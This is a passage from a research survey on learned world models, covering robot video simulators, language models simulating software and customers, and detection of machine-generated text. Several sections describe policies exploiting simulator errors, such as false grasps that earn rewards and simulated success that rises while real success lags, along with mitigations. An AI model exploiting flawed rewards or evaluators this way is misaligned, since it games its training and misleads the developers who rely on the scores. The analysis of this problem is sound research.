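The bound holds only if the simulator's error stays below a limit in every state the policy reaches. Developers usually measure the average error on held-out recordings, which is easier. A policy that behaves differently from the agents in those recordings will reach other states, where that average may not reflect the simulator's error. Even in familiar states, the average can hide the errors that matter. For example, a cube takes up a small part of a camera image, so a simulator can predict almost every pixel correctly and still be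 wrong about whether the cube is in the gripper.

A planner can also fail when its simulator makes no errors. Many planners compress each image into a latent state, a list of numbers, and prefer plans whose predicted latent state is close to that of the goal. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that perfect prediction does not make the distance between latent states meaningful. Multiplying one of the numbers by 100 throughout the model and adjusting the simulator to match keeps every prediction exact but can make a different goal appear closer.

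One test used two learned simulators, LeWorldModel and PLDM, in a game where an agent must go through a doorway to reach the next room. Two points on opposite sides of the wall can be close in a straight line but far apart on foot. On the longer routes, a standard planner using LeWorldModel succeeded 13.3 percent of the time when it minimised distance in the simulator's latent space, and 73.0 percent when it used a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining instead. The same change made little difference with PLDM, where success went from 52.0 to 49.3 percent, so a better measure of progress isn't always enough.

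A model can also be useful for planning without reconstructing what the agent observes. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of MuZero, a program that plans successfully in games using a model that predicts only what planning requires, such as rewards and the values of positions. A developer who chose between simulators by image quality could not recognise this model's strengths.

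### Simulator exploitation

Optimisation makes the simulator's errors more harmful than their average size suggests. Suppose a robot could try 1,000 different grasps, of which 10 would work. A simulator correctly predicts those 10 successes but also predicts success for 1 percent of the others. Its predictions are correct for 99 percent of the grasps, but about half of the roughly 20 successes it predicts are false. A planner that picks any grasp predicted to succeed will therefore fail about half the time.

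The same thing happens with errors that average zero. If 100 plans are equally good and the simulator scores them with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the top score will be about 2.5 too high on average. With 10,000 plans, it will be about 3.9 too high. Searching more plans therefore increases the overestimate, even though the simulator has not changed.

To see what this costs, write J(π) for the real value of a policy π and J(π) + δ(π) for its value in the simulator. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest simulated value and π* the one that is really best. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* in the simulator,

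J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ δ(π̂) − δ(π*)

The loss from choosing π̂ instead of π* is at most the simulator's overestimate of π̂ minus its overestimate of π*. If the simulator overestimates every policy by the same amount, the choice doesn't change. Errors that differ between policies can lead to a worse choice, and training tends to find the policies that the simulator overestimates most.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses this difference to define exploitability. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It also derives a horizon within which a policy can avoid a weaker form of exploitation, which is consistent with the error bound favoring short rollouts.

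Sommer and Schilling observed exploitation directly in a robot task. Their planner, RP1, starts with a plan of no movement and improves it over a few rounds. In each round, it runs the plan through the simulator, estimates how far the predicted result is from the goal, and computes how that estimate would change with each action. A trained network then uses these results to revise the plan. RP1 needs 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the strongest standard method.

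Researchers trained RP1 on a frozen simulator, then tested it on a benchmark in which a robot arm moves a cube. When they examined its failures with LeWorldModel, they found that the gripper had missed the cube, but the simulator had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. A better planner could not fix this, because the plan was already good under the simulator's predictions.

Their remedy was a round of Dyna, in which they ran the trained planner in the benchmark, retrained the simulator on the resulting rollouts, including the failures, and then retrained the planner. They report a "hard" score, which measures how much of the possible improvement over doing nothing a planner achieves. This adjustment matters because the cube already counts as at its goal in 56 percent of the shorter tasks. The hard score rose from 83.4 to 88.6 percent with LeWorldModel and from 66.6 to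 84.8 percent with PLDM.

These gains are useful, but the environment that supplied the failures was a conventional simulation, and nobody has shown the same gains on a physical robot. Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds of retraining and reported the better one for each simulator, chosen on separate validation tasks. The first round was better for LeWorldModel and the second for PLDM, so further retraining doesn't always help. They found far fewer false grasps in LeWorldModel after retraining, but they say it is still unclear when exploitation will return.

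### False successes in robot training

A policy that learns from simulated video can also exploit the simulator's errors. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The training takes place in a simulator, a video generator with about 5 billion parameters. A small classifier checks each predicted frame and gives a reward if the task appears complete. When the simulator shows a successful grasp that would have failed in reality, the classifier rewards it, and the policy learns to repeat the movements that led to it.

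WoVR tries to limit this in several ways. The simulator always receives the episode's first frame along with the most recent ones, which helps keep the scene from drifting. When Jiang and colleagues removed that first frame, the Fréchet Inception Distance of 512-frame videos rose from 36.7 to 73.9. They also start some rollouts close to the point where the policy usually fails, and update the simulator once with recordings of the improved policy.

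They tested the method on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, with 2,500 benchmark trajectories for each group of tasks. Starting from policies that had seen one demonstration per task, they obtained these average success rates:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% |
| Practice in the benchmark itself | 44.6% |
| WMPO, an earlier learned-simulator method | 50.9% |
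| WoVR | 69.5% |

With so few trajectories, practice in a learned simulator worked better than direct practice, because the policy could reuse, over many rollouts, what the simulator had learned from them. Simulator quality mattered most in long tasks, where WMPO left performance at 13.8 percent and WoVR reached 35.8 percent.

WoVR also worked on physical robots. Over three tasks with a Franka arm, success rose from 51.1 to 80.0 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for WMPO. On an AgileX Piper, which has less precise control, it rose from 15.5 to 28.9 percent. The improvement on the Franka is much larger than chance would explain, but each task had only 30 trials, and some individual results are weak. Towel folding went from 3 successes to 6, and WoVR beat WMPO at opening a drawer by one trial.

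The training curves show the exploitation more clearly than the final scores do. Before Jiang and colleagues refreshed the simulator, the policy's success rate in simulated rollouts could keep rising while its success rate on the benchmark lagged behind, so a developer who watched only the simulated rate would have missed the gap. The two rates agreed better after the refresh.

### Short rollouts from real states

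The error bound grows with the length of a rollout, so one precaution is to keep rollouts short. A program can simulate 10 steps from a recorded state, then start again from another recorded state, instead of simulating 50 steps in one rollout. When L is 1.1 and e is 0.01, this lowers the bound from 11.6 to 0.16. Timor and colleagues describe this as the approach of model-based policy optimisation, a 2019 method that added short rollouts to its training data.

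Training a policy on short rollouts still requires an estimate of the total reward after the rollout ends. A value model usually provides this estimate, as in Dreamer 4, which also starts its rollouts from recorded situations. The value model is also learned, so shortening the rollout replaces some simulator error with error in the value model. Short rollouts also stay close to recorded states, so the policy gets little training in situations outside the recordings.

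WoVR starts its rollouts shortly before the step at which the original policy tends to fail on a task, so the simulator receives real frames of the robot approaching the object and only has to predict the difficult part. When Jiang and colleagues started every rollout from the beginning instead, average success over two groups of LIBERO tasks fell from 82.5 to 79.7 percent. Starting later adds little overhead, but someone has to choose the starting step for each task.

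### Disagreement and penalties for uncertainty

Developers can also detect when the simulator is probably wrong. They train several simulators from different random starting weights, give them all the same state and action, and measure how much their predictions differ. In situations like those in the recordings, training makes the predictions similar. In other situations the predictions often differ, and the program can then end the rollout or give it less weight.

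This costs several times as much training and computing, which matters when one simulator has billions of parameters. It also misses errors that the simulators share. Write the prediction of simulator i as

f̂ᵢ = f + b + uᵢ

where f is the true outcome, b is an error common to all of them, and uᵢ is an error specific to one. The difference between two predictions is uᵢ − uⱼ, and b cancels out. If the recordings contain many successful grasps and almost no misses, every simulator trained on them may predict that the cube attaches to the arm, and they will agree completely.

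Once a program has a measure of uncertainty u, it can subtract it from the predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Suppose one plan has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, while another has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 1. With λ = 1, the scores are 6 and 7, so the program chooses the safer plan. With λ = 0.5, they are 8 and 7.5, so it chooses the riskier one. The policy can still exploit errors if λ is too small, but if λ is too large, it stays with what the recordings contain and hardly improves. Choosing λ well takes real trials, which a developer may have wanted to avoid.

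*HaWMPO* (2026) applies this idea to video. A separate model scores how unreliable each part of a rollout looks, and the program reduces the reward for the worst parts. That avoids training several video simulators, but the policy may learn to exploit errors in the scoring model as well.

Dreamer 4 penalises unfamiliar behaviour instead of measured uncertainty. It keeps a frozen copy of the policy trained to imitate human players and adds a penalty of 0.3 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the copy. This takes little compute and needs no estimate of the simulator's error. But it also discourages good actions that the human players seldom took, including some whose outcomes the simulator predicts accurately.

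### Refreshing with real rollouts

All of these methods limit the use of a faulty simulator, while new recordings can correct it. The procedure is simple:

1. Train the simulator on recordings from the current policy.
2. Improve the policy in the simulator.
3. Run the new policy in the real environment and record what happens, including the failures.
4. Retrain the simulator on the enlarged set of recordings, and continue from the second step.

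The new recordings are especially valuable because optimisation pushes the policy to exploit the simulator's errors. If the policy has learned to rely on a grasp that succeeds only in the simulator, it will attempt that grasp in reality and produce a recording of the miss.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether this matters more than having extra data. With 1,500 recordings of the original policy, average success over two groups of tasks was 75.8 percent. Adding 1,000 more recordings of the same policy raised it only to 77.5 percent, while adding 1,000 of the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5 percent. This comparison is probably the best evidence that Sommer and Schilling's gain also came partly from the kind of data they added, not only the amount.

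Refreshing the simulator requires robot time, people to reset the scene and label the outcomes, and a setting where failures are acceptable. A car maker can't let a half-trained policy crash cars to improve its simulator. The correction also goes out of date as the policy changes. WoVR refreshed its simulator only once in these tests, to keep the cost down, so the tests don't show how often a longer training run would need new recordings.

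### Dividing a budget between dynamics and reward data

Training a policy in a learned simulator takes two kinds of data: transitions, which train the simulator to predict what happens next, and reward labels, which train the reward model to predict how good that outcome is. Reward labels are often more expensive because an expert may have to provide them. Timor and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed budget between the two.

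They assume that each error falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent α for dynamics and β for reward. Their bound on the error in total reward has the form Pε_dyn + Qε_rew, where ε_dyn and ε_rew are the two prediction errors, and P and Q measure how strongly each affects the total. If D is the money spent on transitions, one more unit of spending reduces the first term by αPε_dyn/D. The same reasoning for the reward budget R gives βQε_rew/R. At the best split, the last unit spent on each brings the same reduction, so

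D/R = αPε_dyn / (βQε_rew)

This restates their result in terms of money instead of numbers of samples. A longer horizon gives dynamics errors more steps in which to grow, which increases P and shifts spending toward transitions.

They then measured the two exponents in an artificial environment built from small random networks. Reward error fell with an exponent of 0.96 and dynamics error with an exponent of 0.11, so halving the reward error takes about twice as much data, while halving the dynamics error takes more than 500 times as much. As a budget grows, the reward error soon becomes minor, and most of the additional money should go to transitions. With these exponents, if spending on transitions rises a hundredfold, spending on reward labels should rise about fourteenfold.

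The exponents come from one environment, where the reward is a single number and the state has many dimensions, so they will differ in other systems. The formula is also hard to apply. When Timor and colleagues computed P and Q from worst-case sensitivities, the recommended ratio of transitions to reward labels was typically about 2,000 times too high. When they measured sensitivities for the actual policy, the error was usually around 5 percent, but they acknowledge that such measurements may be impractical for large systems. The direction of the advice is therefore more useful than any particular ratio.

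Their analysis of faulty reward labels is easier to use. As with filtered data, a larger amount averages out random mistakes but not systematic ones. For a basic training method called REINFORCE, which makes the actions in high-reward rollouts more likely, the expected squared error of an update is

V/K + ‖∇B‖²

where K is the number of rollouts, V is the variance from a single rollout, and ∇B is the change in direction that a systematic bias in the labels causes. If a success classifier accepts a cube that is merely near the gripper, running more rollouts only teaches the policy that mistake more reliably.

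When labelling errors are random, careful labels are better if doubling the resources spent on labelling each rollout cuts the variance of the noise by more than half. Otherwise, it's better to collect more of the less careful labels. Jiang and colleagues faced a similar tradeoff with their reward model. A large model that graded progress on an 11-level scale made early learning faster, but it tripled the time needed for rollouts and led to about the same final performance as the small classifier.

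### Ranking policies without real trials

Many developers use learned simulators to compare finished policies, and the evidence for this use is encouraging. The policies were usually trained elsewhere, so they haven't adapted to the simulator's mistakes.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six robot policies in 90 matched sessions. A learned simulator received the first image of each session and the actions the policy had taken, and generated a video of the result. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, then judged whether the policy had succeeded at the task. The predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983. *OSCAR* (2026) used a similar procedure for seven policies in 65 sessions and also found a significant correlation.

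The correlation of 0.983 comes from six policies, so its 95 percent interval, by the usual approximation, runs from about 0.85 to nearly 1. These tests also replayed recorded actions, which is easier than letting a policy respond to simulated images. A policy that receives a wrong image may choose a different action, and the simulator must then predict the consequences of that action too. *PlayWorld* (2026) ran policies interactively and found a correlation of 0.88, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials for each policy. It attributes large discrepancies in other simulators to false successes.

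Correlation also ignores constant errors. If three policies really succeed 20, 30 and 40 percent of the time and the simulator predicts 60, 70 and 80 percent, the correlation is perfect. Researchers often report rank violation as well. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains it as a penalty for each pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order, weighted by the real difference in their performance. Neither measure shows whether a policy is good enough to use.

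Learned simulators seem to err mostly in the optimistic direction. Both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier than they were in reality, although the study had only five real trials for each policy and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared simulators with a physics simulation in 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. A line fitted to the ordinary simulator's results was

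predicted rate = 0.919 × true rate + 0.087

so a policy that never succeeded would get a score of nearly 9 percent, while one that always succeeded would get about the right score. The excess came from completed tasks that the simulator showed after failed grasps. Extra training to make the simulator follow the robot's actions more faithfully reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

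Generating each frame in fewer steps makes a simulator faster, but it can also reverse the simulator's ranking of robot policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested this with three policies on 17 tasks. With only two steps per frame, simulators whose internal representation had been trained just to reconstruct images ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on the real robot. Simulators whose representation had also been trained to be predictable over time kept the correct order.

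Ma and colleagues, most of whom work with the company GigaAI, studied what makes a simulator reliable for this purpose. They joined 324,000 short simulated segments into episodes of 20 to 30 segments each and had people compare the episodes with real recordings. They found that responding faithfully to the robot's actions over a long episode mattered more than producing realistic images. A convincing video can still end with the wrong outcome, so their scoring scheme gives more credit to a distorted video with the right outcome than to a clean one with the wrong outcome.

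All of this evidence is weaker for policies trained inside the simulator that evaluates them. Wang and colleagues note that such a test's value depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system under test. In WoVR, simulated success could rise without a matching rise on the benchmark, so the version of the policy with the highest simulated score could have been the one that exploited the simulator most. A second simulator trained on different recordings would be a better evaluator, but only real trials can reveal the errors that both simulators share.

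## Language models standing in for software, websites and people

An agent that books flights or manages a calendar works mostly through text. It sends a command to a program, reads the reply and decides what to do next. A language model can take the program's place by writing the replies, so the agent practises in a simulator that predicts words instead of video frames.

Besides the cost of real practice, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists safety and data privacy among the reasons for using a language model in place of the real environment. An agent that deletes something from a live website can't undo it, and most sites can't be reset. Engineers can build a replica by hand, but that takes a long time and covers only the situations they thought of. A language model can imitate the site from little more than a description of the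 available commands and a few recorded examples.

### One simulated step

Like a video simulator, a language model acting as a simulator takes a state and an action and produces a new state. The state is the contents of the simulated system's records. The model also writes feedback for the agent to read and sometimes supplies a reward at the end of a task.

Suppose a task manager lists task T-002 as "in progress" with no completion time, and the agent sends a command to mark it complete. The real program replies that the task is complete, changes its status and records the time. The agent sees only the reply, and the changed fields have no visible effect until a later action depends on them.

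This example comes from the benchmark in *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026). Several models got the example wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the full record and the program's code, but it changed nothing and replied that the task was already complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the command, citing an unfinished dependency that didn't exist, and MiniMax-M2.7 replied that there was no such task.

### How often the new state is right

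To build the benchmark, Liu and colleagues started with 191 small programs that imitate systems such as booking calendars and fund records. An agent used the programs while a Python interpreter recorded the true result of every command. The researchers selected 400 steps from 167 of the programs. For each step, they gave seven models the state, the command and the code behind it, and asked them to predict the reply and list the changes to the state. They scored the two predictions separately and required an exact match for each.

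In every group of steps where nothing should change, the models got the state right 97.5 to 100 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct states by the number of changes required, with the percentage of correct replies for one group in the last column:

| Model | No change | 1–2 changes | 3–6 changes | 7–12 changes | Correct replies, 3–6 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 22 | 8.5 | 4 | 76.5 |
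| Qwen3.5 | 100 | 46 | 17 | 24 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 40 | 17.5 | 26 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 48 | 17.5 | 18 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 40 | 12 | 16 | 12.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99 | 50 | 16 | 22 | 22 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 44 | 14 | 28 | 81.5 |

A program that never changed anything would also score 100 in the first column, so the scores there are less impressive than they look. It would get 25 percent of the whole benchmark right, compared with 42.3 percent for the best of the seven models.

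Most models did better with seven to twelve changes than with three to six. Liu and colleagues attribute this to repetitive updates, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, where the model only has to repeat one pattern. With five changes, no model scored above 4 percent.

The models produced these results without extended reasoning. When the researchers switched reasoning on, in a test reported in an appendix, accuracy on steps that changed something ranged from 19 to 25 percent, compared with 10 to 23 percent without it. DeepSeek's score nearly doubled, but no other model's score moved by more than three points. A larger set of 1,300 steps showed the same decline: accuracy was 53 to 81 percent on steps with one change and 1 to 6 percent on steps with five. Newer versions of several of these models may do better.

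Exact matching is a harsh test because it can count an answer as wrong over a value the model had no way of finding. One command checked a one-time password and changed five fields, including the time of the check. Qwen3.5 identified all five, but its answer counted as wrong because its time was 34 seconds off. The correct time came from the computer's clock when the program ran.

For the six models that Liu and colleagues counted, values like this appear in 23 to 28 percent of the failures on steps with three or more changes. Even if all those failures counted as successes, the models would get only about 30 to 42 percent of such steps right. Most errors therefore have other causes. Models often left out records that a command creates as a side effect, such as a log entry. When a command processed the return of a piece of rented equipment, four models gave the equipment the same plausible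 status, which appears nowhere in the code, so their agreement didn't show that they were right.

### A correct reply with a wrong record

DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave the right reply even when they got the state wrong. On steps with one to five changes, 60 to 100 percent of their state errors came with a reply that exactly matched the real one.

A plausible reply that doesn't match the simulator's records does more harm than an obvious mistake. Suppose an agent cancels an order, and the simulator replies that the refund is on its way but leaves the order active in its records. The agent has no reason to check and moves on. If a program later inspects the records to decide the reward, the agent goes unrewarded even though it did the right thing. If another model decides the reward by reading the conversation, the mistake goes unnoticed. Training can then teach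 the agent to rely on a command that wouldn't have worked in the real software, which is another case of simulator exploitation. An obvious mistake, such as a false error message, at least gives the agent a reason to try something else, and a developer can find it in the log.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 got the state wrong, their replies matched the program's at most 35 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could make them safer simulators, because a mismatch would warn the developer. But the mismatches came mostly from formatting, as the two models tended to return a bare message where the program returns a structured record containing it. On steps with three changes, none of Claude's replies matched, even though 30 percent of its states were correct, so a mismatch on those steps did not help distinguish wrong states from correct ones.

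### Why agents improve anyway

Two studies found that training in such simulators worked despite error rates like these, at least on their benchmarks.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, built DreamGym around a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model to reason about what an action would do and then write the next state. They trained three small agents in DreamGym with two reinforcement learning methods, then tested them in the actual benchmarks.

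On WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on realistic websites, agents trained only in the DreamGym simulator succeeded 9.1 to 14.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 to 7.3 percent for agents trained on the websites themselves. The paper's results table doesn't support the success rates above 30 percent mentioned in its text. On two benchmarks where direct practice is easier, a shopping site and a set of household tasks, it did better than simulator training in 10 of 12 comparisons. The simulator was probably most useful as preparation. Agents that trained in DreamGym and then took 5,000 steps in the actual benchmark beat agents that took 80,000 steps there without simulation in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

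DreamGym's agents received information from the actual benchmarks indirectly, because the simulator they practiced in had learned from recordings of those benchmarks. The paper lists the agents as using no real data, but it counts only the data from their own practice.

In the second study, simulated practice beat direct practice. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, used OpenAI's o4-mini to play a set of office programs. Their method, Simia, first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated examples, then gave it further practice on tasks in a single application. They tested it on OfficeBench tasks that involve two or three applications:

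| Further practice | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| In the actual programs | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| In the simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

A likely reason is that o4-mini gave better feedback than the software. The actual programs returned a short, fixed error message when a command failed, whereas in one example o4-mini, simulating the software, explained that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected the time. o4-mini is also much better at these tasks than the agent, with scores of 86.3 and 70.9 percent, so its explanations could pass on some of that skill, as a teacher model's output does. One could test whether the benefit came from helpful feedback or accurate simulation by adding equally detailed error messages to the actual programs and repeating the comparison.

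For DreamGym, the difficulty of the tasks may matter more. In a simplified analysis by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, the strength of the learning signal from a task is roughly proportional to

p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's chance of success. This is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and only 0.06 when it succeeds 6 percent of the time, which is about how well agents did after practising on the WebArena-Lite websites. DreamGym can write new tasks near the agent's current level. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues removed this feature, success on WebArena-Lite fell from 13.3 to 7.3 percent, no better than the best result from direct practice. Direct practice was also at a disadvantage there because the websites are slow and hard to reset.

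The studies also measured different things. EnvSimBench counts a step as wrong if any field is wrong, even a log entry that no one will read. DreamGym and Simia measured whether agents completed tasks, and an agent can learn which commands to use and in what order even if the simulator gets many details wrong. Neither study checked its simulator's states against the actual software, so the results don't show how much error the agents tolerated. Chen, Zhao and colleagues did have GPT-4o grade 100 simulated episodes for consistency and factual errors, but a model that reads only the text may miss an error in the underlying record if the reply is plausible.

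### Drift

EnvSimBench gives the model the correct state at every step. Many simulators store no state and have to infer it from the conversation so far. If they infer it incorrectly, or an earlier change is no longer in their context, later replies can contradict what the agent has already done, a problem called state drift.

The problem is worse in situations the recordings don't cover. In an example from Li, Inan and colleagues, an agent asks for the details of a customer the simulator has no record of, and the simulator invents an email address, a date of birth and a credit card. This is a reasonable way to keep the exercise going, but every later reply has to agree with the invented record. The simulator also has to invent more as training leads the agent to pages and commands outside the recordings.

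Even small error rates add up over a long task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, cite single-step accuracy of about 99 percent for models fine-tuned on small text-based worlds. If errors are independent, a 50-step episode has a 61 percent chance of having no errors. With 90 percent accuracy, the chance is about 0.5 percent. The rollout bound for physical simulators doesn't apply directly, because a wrong field isn't a small distance from the right one. The wrong field may never matter, or it may change every reply that depends on it.

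DreamGym reduces drift by showing the simulator the whole episode so far, along with similar episodes from a store. Without the history, its episodes often wandered off topic. But the store also takes in new simulated episodes, so the simulator can later be shown an invented page as an example.

### Keeping the state in a program

A more reliable remedy is to keep the state in ordinary software. A language model writes the program once, and the program then carries out every command. Li, Wang and colleagues call this approach "code-as-world-model" and find that it gives more reproducible results where precise rules can describe the system. A cancelled order stays cancelled 50 steps later because the database still lists it as cancelled. The program can also read the clock, which removes the errors that no language model could avoid.

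Training a specialised simulator seems to help less when a state involves many changes. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on about 6,200 steps from other environments. The fine-tuned model got 45.3 percent of states right overall, more than any of the seven larger models, but only 2 percent of those with five changes.

Running a program reliably shows what it does, but not whether it resembles the system it imitates. If the model that wrote an airline simulator left out a rule against late refunds, the simulator will grant late refunds every time. EnvSimBench could have the same problem, because its reference programs came from an automated generator. Li, Jin and colleagues note that researchers have good methods for checking whether generated environments work correctly, but have done much less to measure how closely they match the systems they imitate.

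A program is also a poor fit for anything without precise rules, such as what a customer will say. Developers can use a database for the records and a language model for the conversation.

### Simulated customers

τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, divides the work this way. It keeps flights and orders in a database and checks the final contents, while a language model plays the customer. Two groups replaced that model with real people to see what changed.

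*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people and more like one another. They tended to give all their information at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, where people would object. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often than they did with people. The simulated users also rated the agents too generously.

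The researchers combined six measures of similarity into a score out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, models that did better on general tests didn't reliably make better simulated users. The four models specially trained to behave like users or people scored only 46.9 to 67.2.

Four of the six measures compare features of the conversation, such as politeness, using

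100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's value for a feature and H is the human value. If 20 percent of people and 5 percent of simulated users expressed frustration, the score would be 40. A measure like this can miss a loss of variation. A simulator could match people's average politeness exactly even if every simulated customer were equally polite, and an agent trained with it would never meet a rude one.

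For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, where the agent had succeeded with a simulated user in 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of five runs. The simulated average was therefore 50 percent. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time. Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in that average, and the average gap within a difficulty level was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60 percent of simulated runs.

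Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. An agent that has a 20 percent chance of completing a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some of those tasks were easier than they appeared. Repeating the simulated runs would show how much of the gap remains.

The simulated users also represented some groups better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, respectively, although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

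Changing the simulated user can change an agent's score even when the agent stays the same. A GPT-4o agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Sonnet 4.5 did. A simulated user may also favour one agent over another, for instance by giving it more positive feedback. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately introduced such favouritism. The favouritism changed the agents' scores and rankings, but three sets of tests for judging simulated users failed to detect it. A developer who compares agents should therefore be wary of a simulated user built on the same model as one of them.

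### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers also ask language models to answer surveys in place of people, usually by describing a person and asking how that person would respond. According to earlier work that Seshadri and colleagues review, models tend to reflect opinions common in Western countries and among wealthy and liberal groups. Adding a demographic description to the prompt has had mixed results and sometimes produces stereotypes.

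A simulated survey can get the overall result nearly right and still misrepresent the people in it. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 70 percent of one and 40 percent of the other support a policy, so overall support is 55 percent. If a language model answers for each person by always giving the most likely answer for their group, everyone in the first group supports the policy and no one in the second does. Overall support in the simulation is 50 percent, but the difference between the groups has grown from 30 points to 100, and all disagreement within them has disappeared.

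More simulated answers wouldn't fix this, because they all come from one model. If the correlation between their errors is just 0.05, the formula for correlated estimates makes 1,000 simulated respondents equivalent to about 20 independent ones, so a margin of error calculated for 1,000 people would be about seven times too narrow.

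## Detecting generated data and the damage it does

A file of survey answers doesn't show whether people or a model produced it, and neither does most of the text that developers collect. They can look for signs of generated data in each document, in the statistics of a whole corpus, or in the behaviour of a model after training.

### Classifiers, watermarks and provenance records

A classifier can check text without access to the model that wrote it. Supervised classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Open Pangram, from the detection company Pangram, is a 3-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on such examples. Zero-shot classifiers use no labelled examples and instead rely on the fact that models tend to write text that other models can easily predict. Binoculars, for example, measures a text's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the text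 poorly. It then divides the perplexity by a measure of how low a probability the same model assigns to a second model's predictions for that text. This corrects for subjects that make any text hard to predict.

Visokay and colleagues tested the detectors Open Pangram and Binoculars. On RAID, a benchmark that covers many generators and subjects, Open Pangram caught 72.0 percent of fully machine-written English text and Binoculars caught 72.7 percent. On texts that people and models had written together, Open Pangram flagged 94.2 percent and Binoculars 34.1 percent. Both did badly outside English, catching 36.3 and 15.1 percent respectively.

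A classifier also does worse on subjects and generators it hasn't seen. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained one on text from 27 language models. Its accuracy fell from 94.8 percent on text similar to its training data to 86.1 percent on new subjects and an unfamiliar model. Editing and paraphrasing can make a classifier less accurate too, by changing the word choices it relies on. A text written partly by a person and partly by a model may have no single right label, so Open Pangram gives a score between 0 and 1 and lets the user choose the cutoff.

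Watermarks need the generator's cooperation. In a common design, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the generator slightly favours green tokens. Someone with the key then counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens and computes

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

which is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds chance. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is 5.7, which human text would almost never reach. Suppose an editor then replaces half of the tokens at random. The signal survives only where a token and the one before it both remain, which is about a quarter of positions. The expected count falls to 110 and z to 1.4, a value that about 8 percent of human texts would exceed. A 2,000-token text with the same amount of editing would still have a z of 4.5, so watermarks work much better on long documents.

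In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) consider text watermarks easy to circumvent and doubt that laws based on them will be adequate. They suggest verifying human origin instead, with records similar to those of C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. If anyone changes the file, the signature no longer matches. But copying the text to a new page doesn't copy the record, so a missing record is only weak evidence that a model wrote the text. A person can also sign text that a model wrote.

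None of these methods measures whether a text is based on observation. Generated text may be a rephrasing of an accurate weather log, and a person may have typed out something a chatbot made up.

### What a filter leaves in and takes out

Suppose machines wrote a share m of a corpus. A detector catches a share s of the machine text and wrongly flags a share f of the human text. If the developer deletes everything it flags, the machine-written share of what remains is

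m(1 − s) / [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)(1 − f)]

With m at 35 percent and f at 2 percent, this gives:

| Machine text caught | Machine text kept, as a share of the original corpus | Human text kept, as a share of the original corpus | Machine-written share of the kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.75% | 63.7% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 14% | 63.7% | 18.0% |

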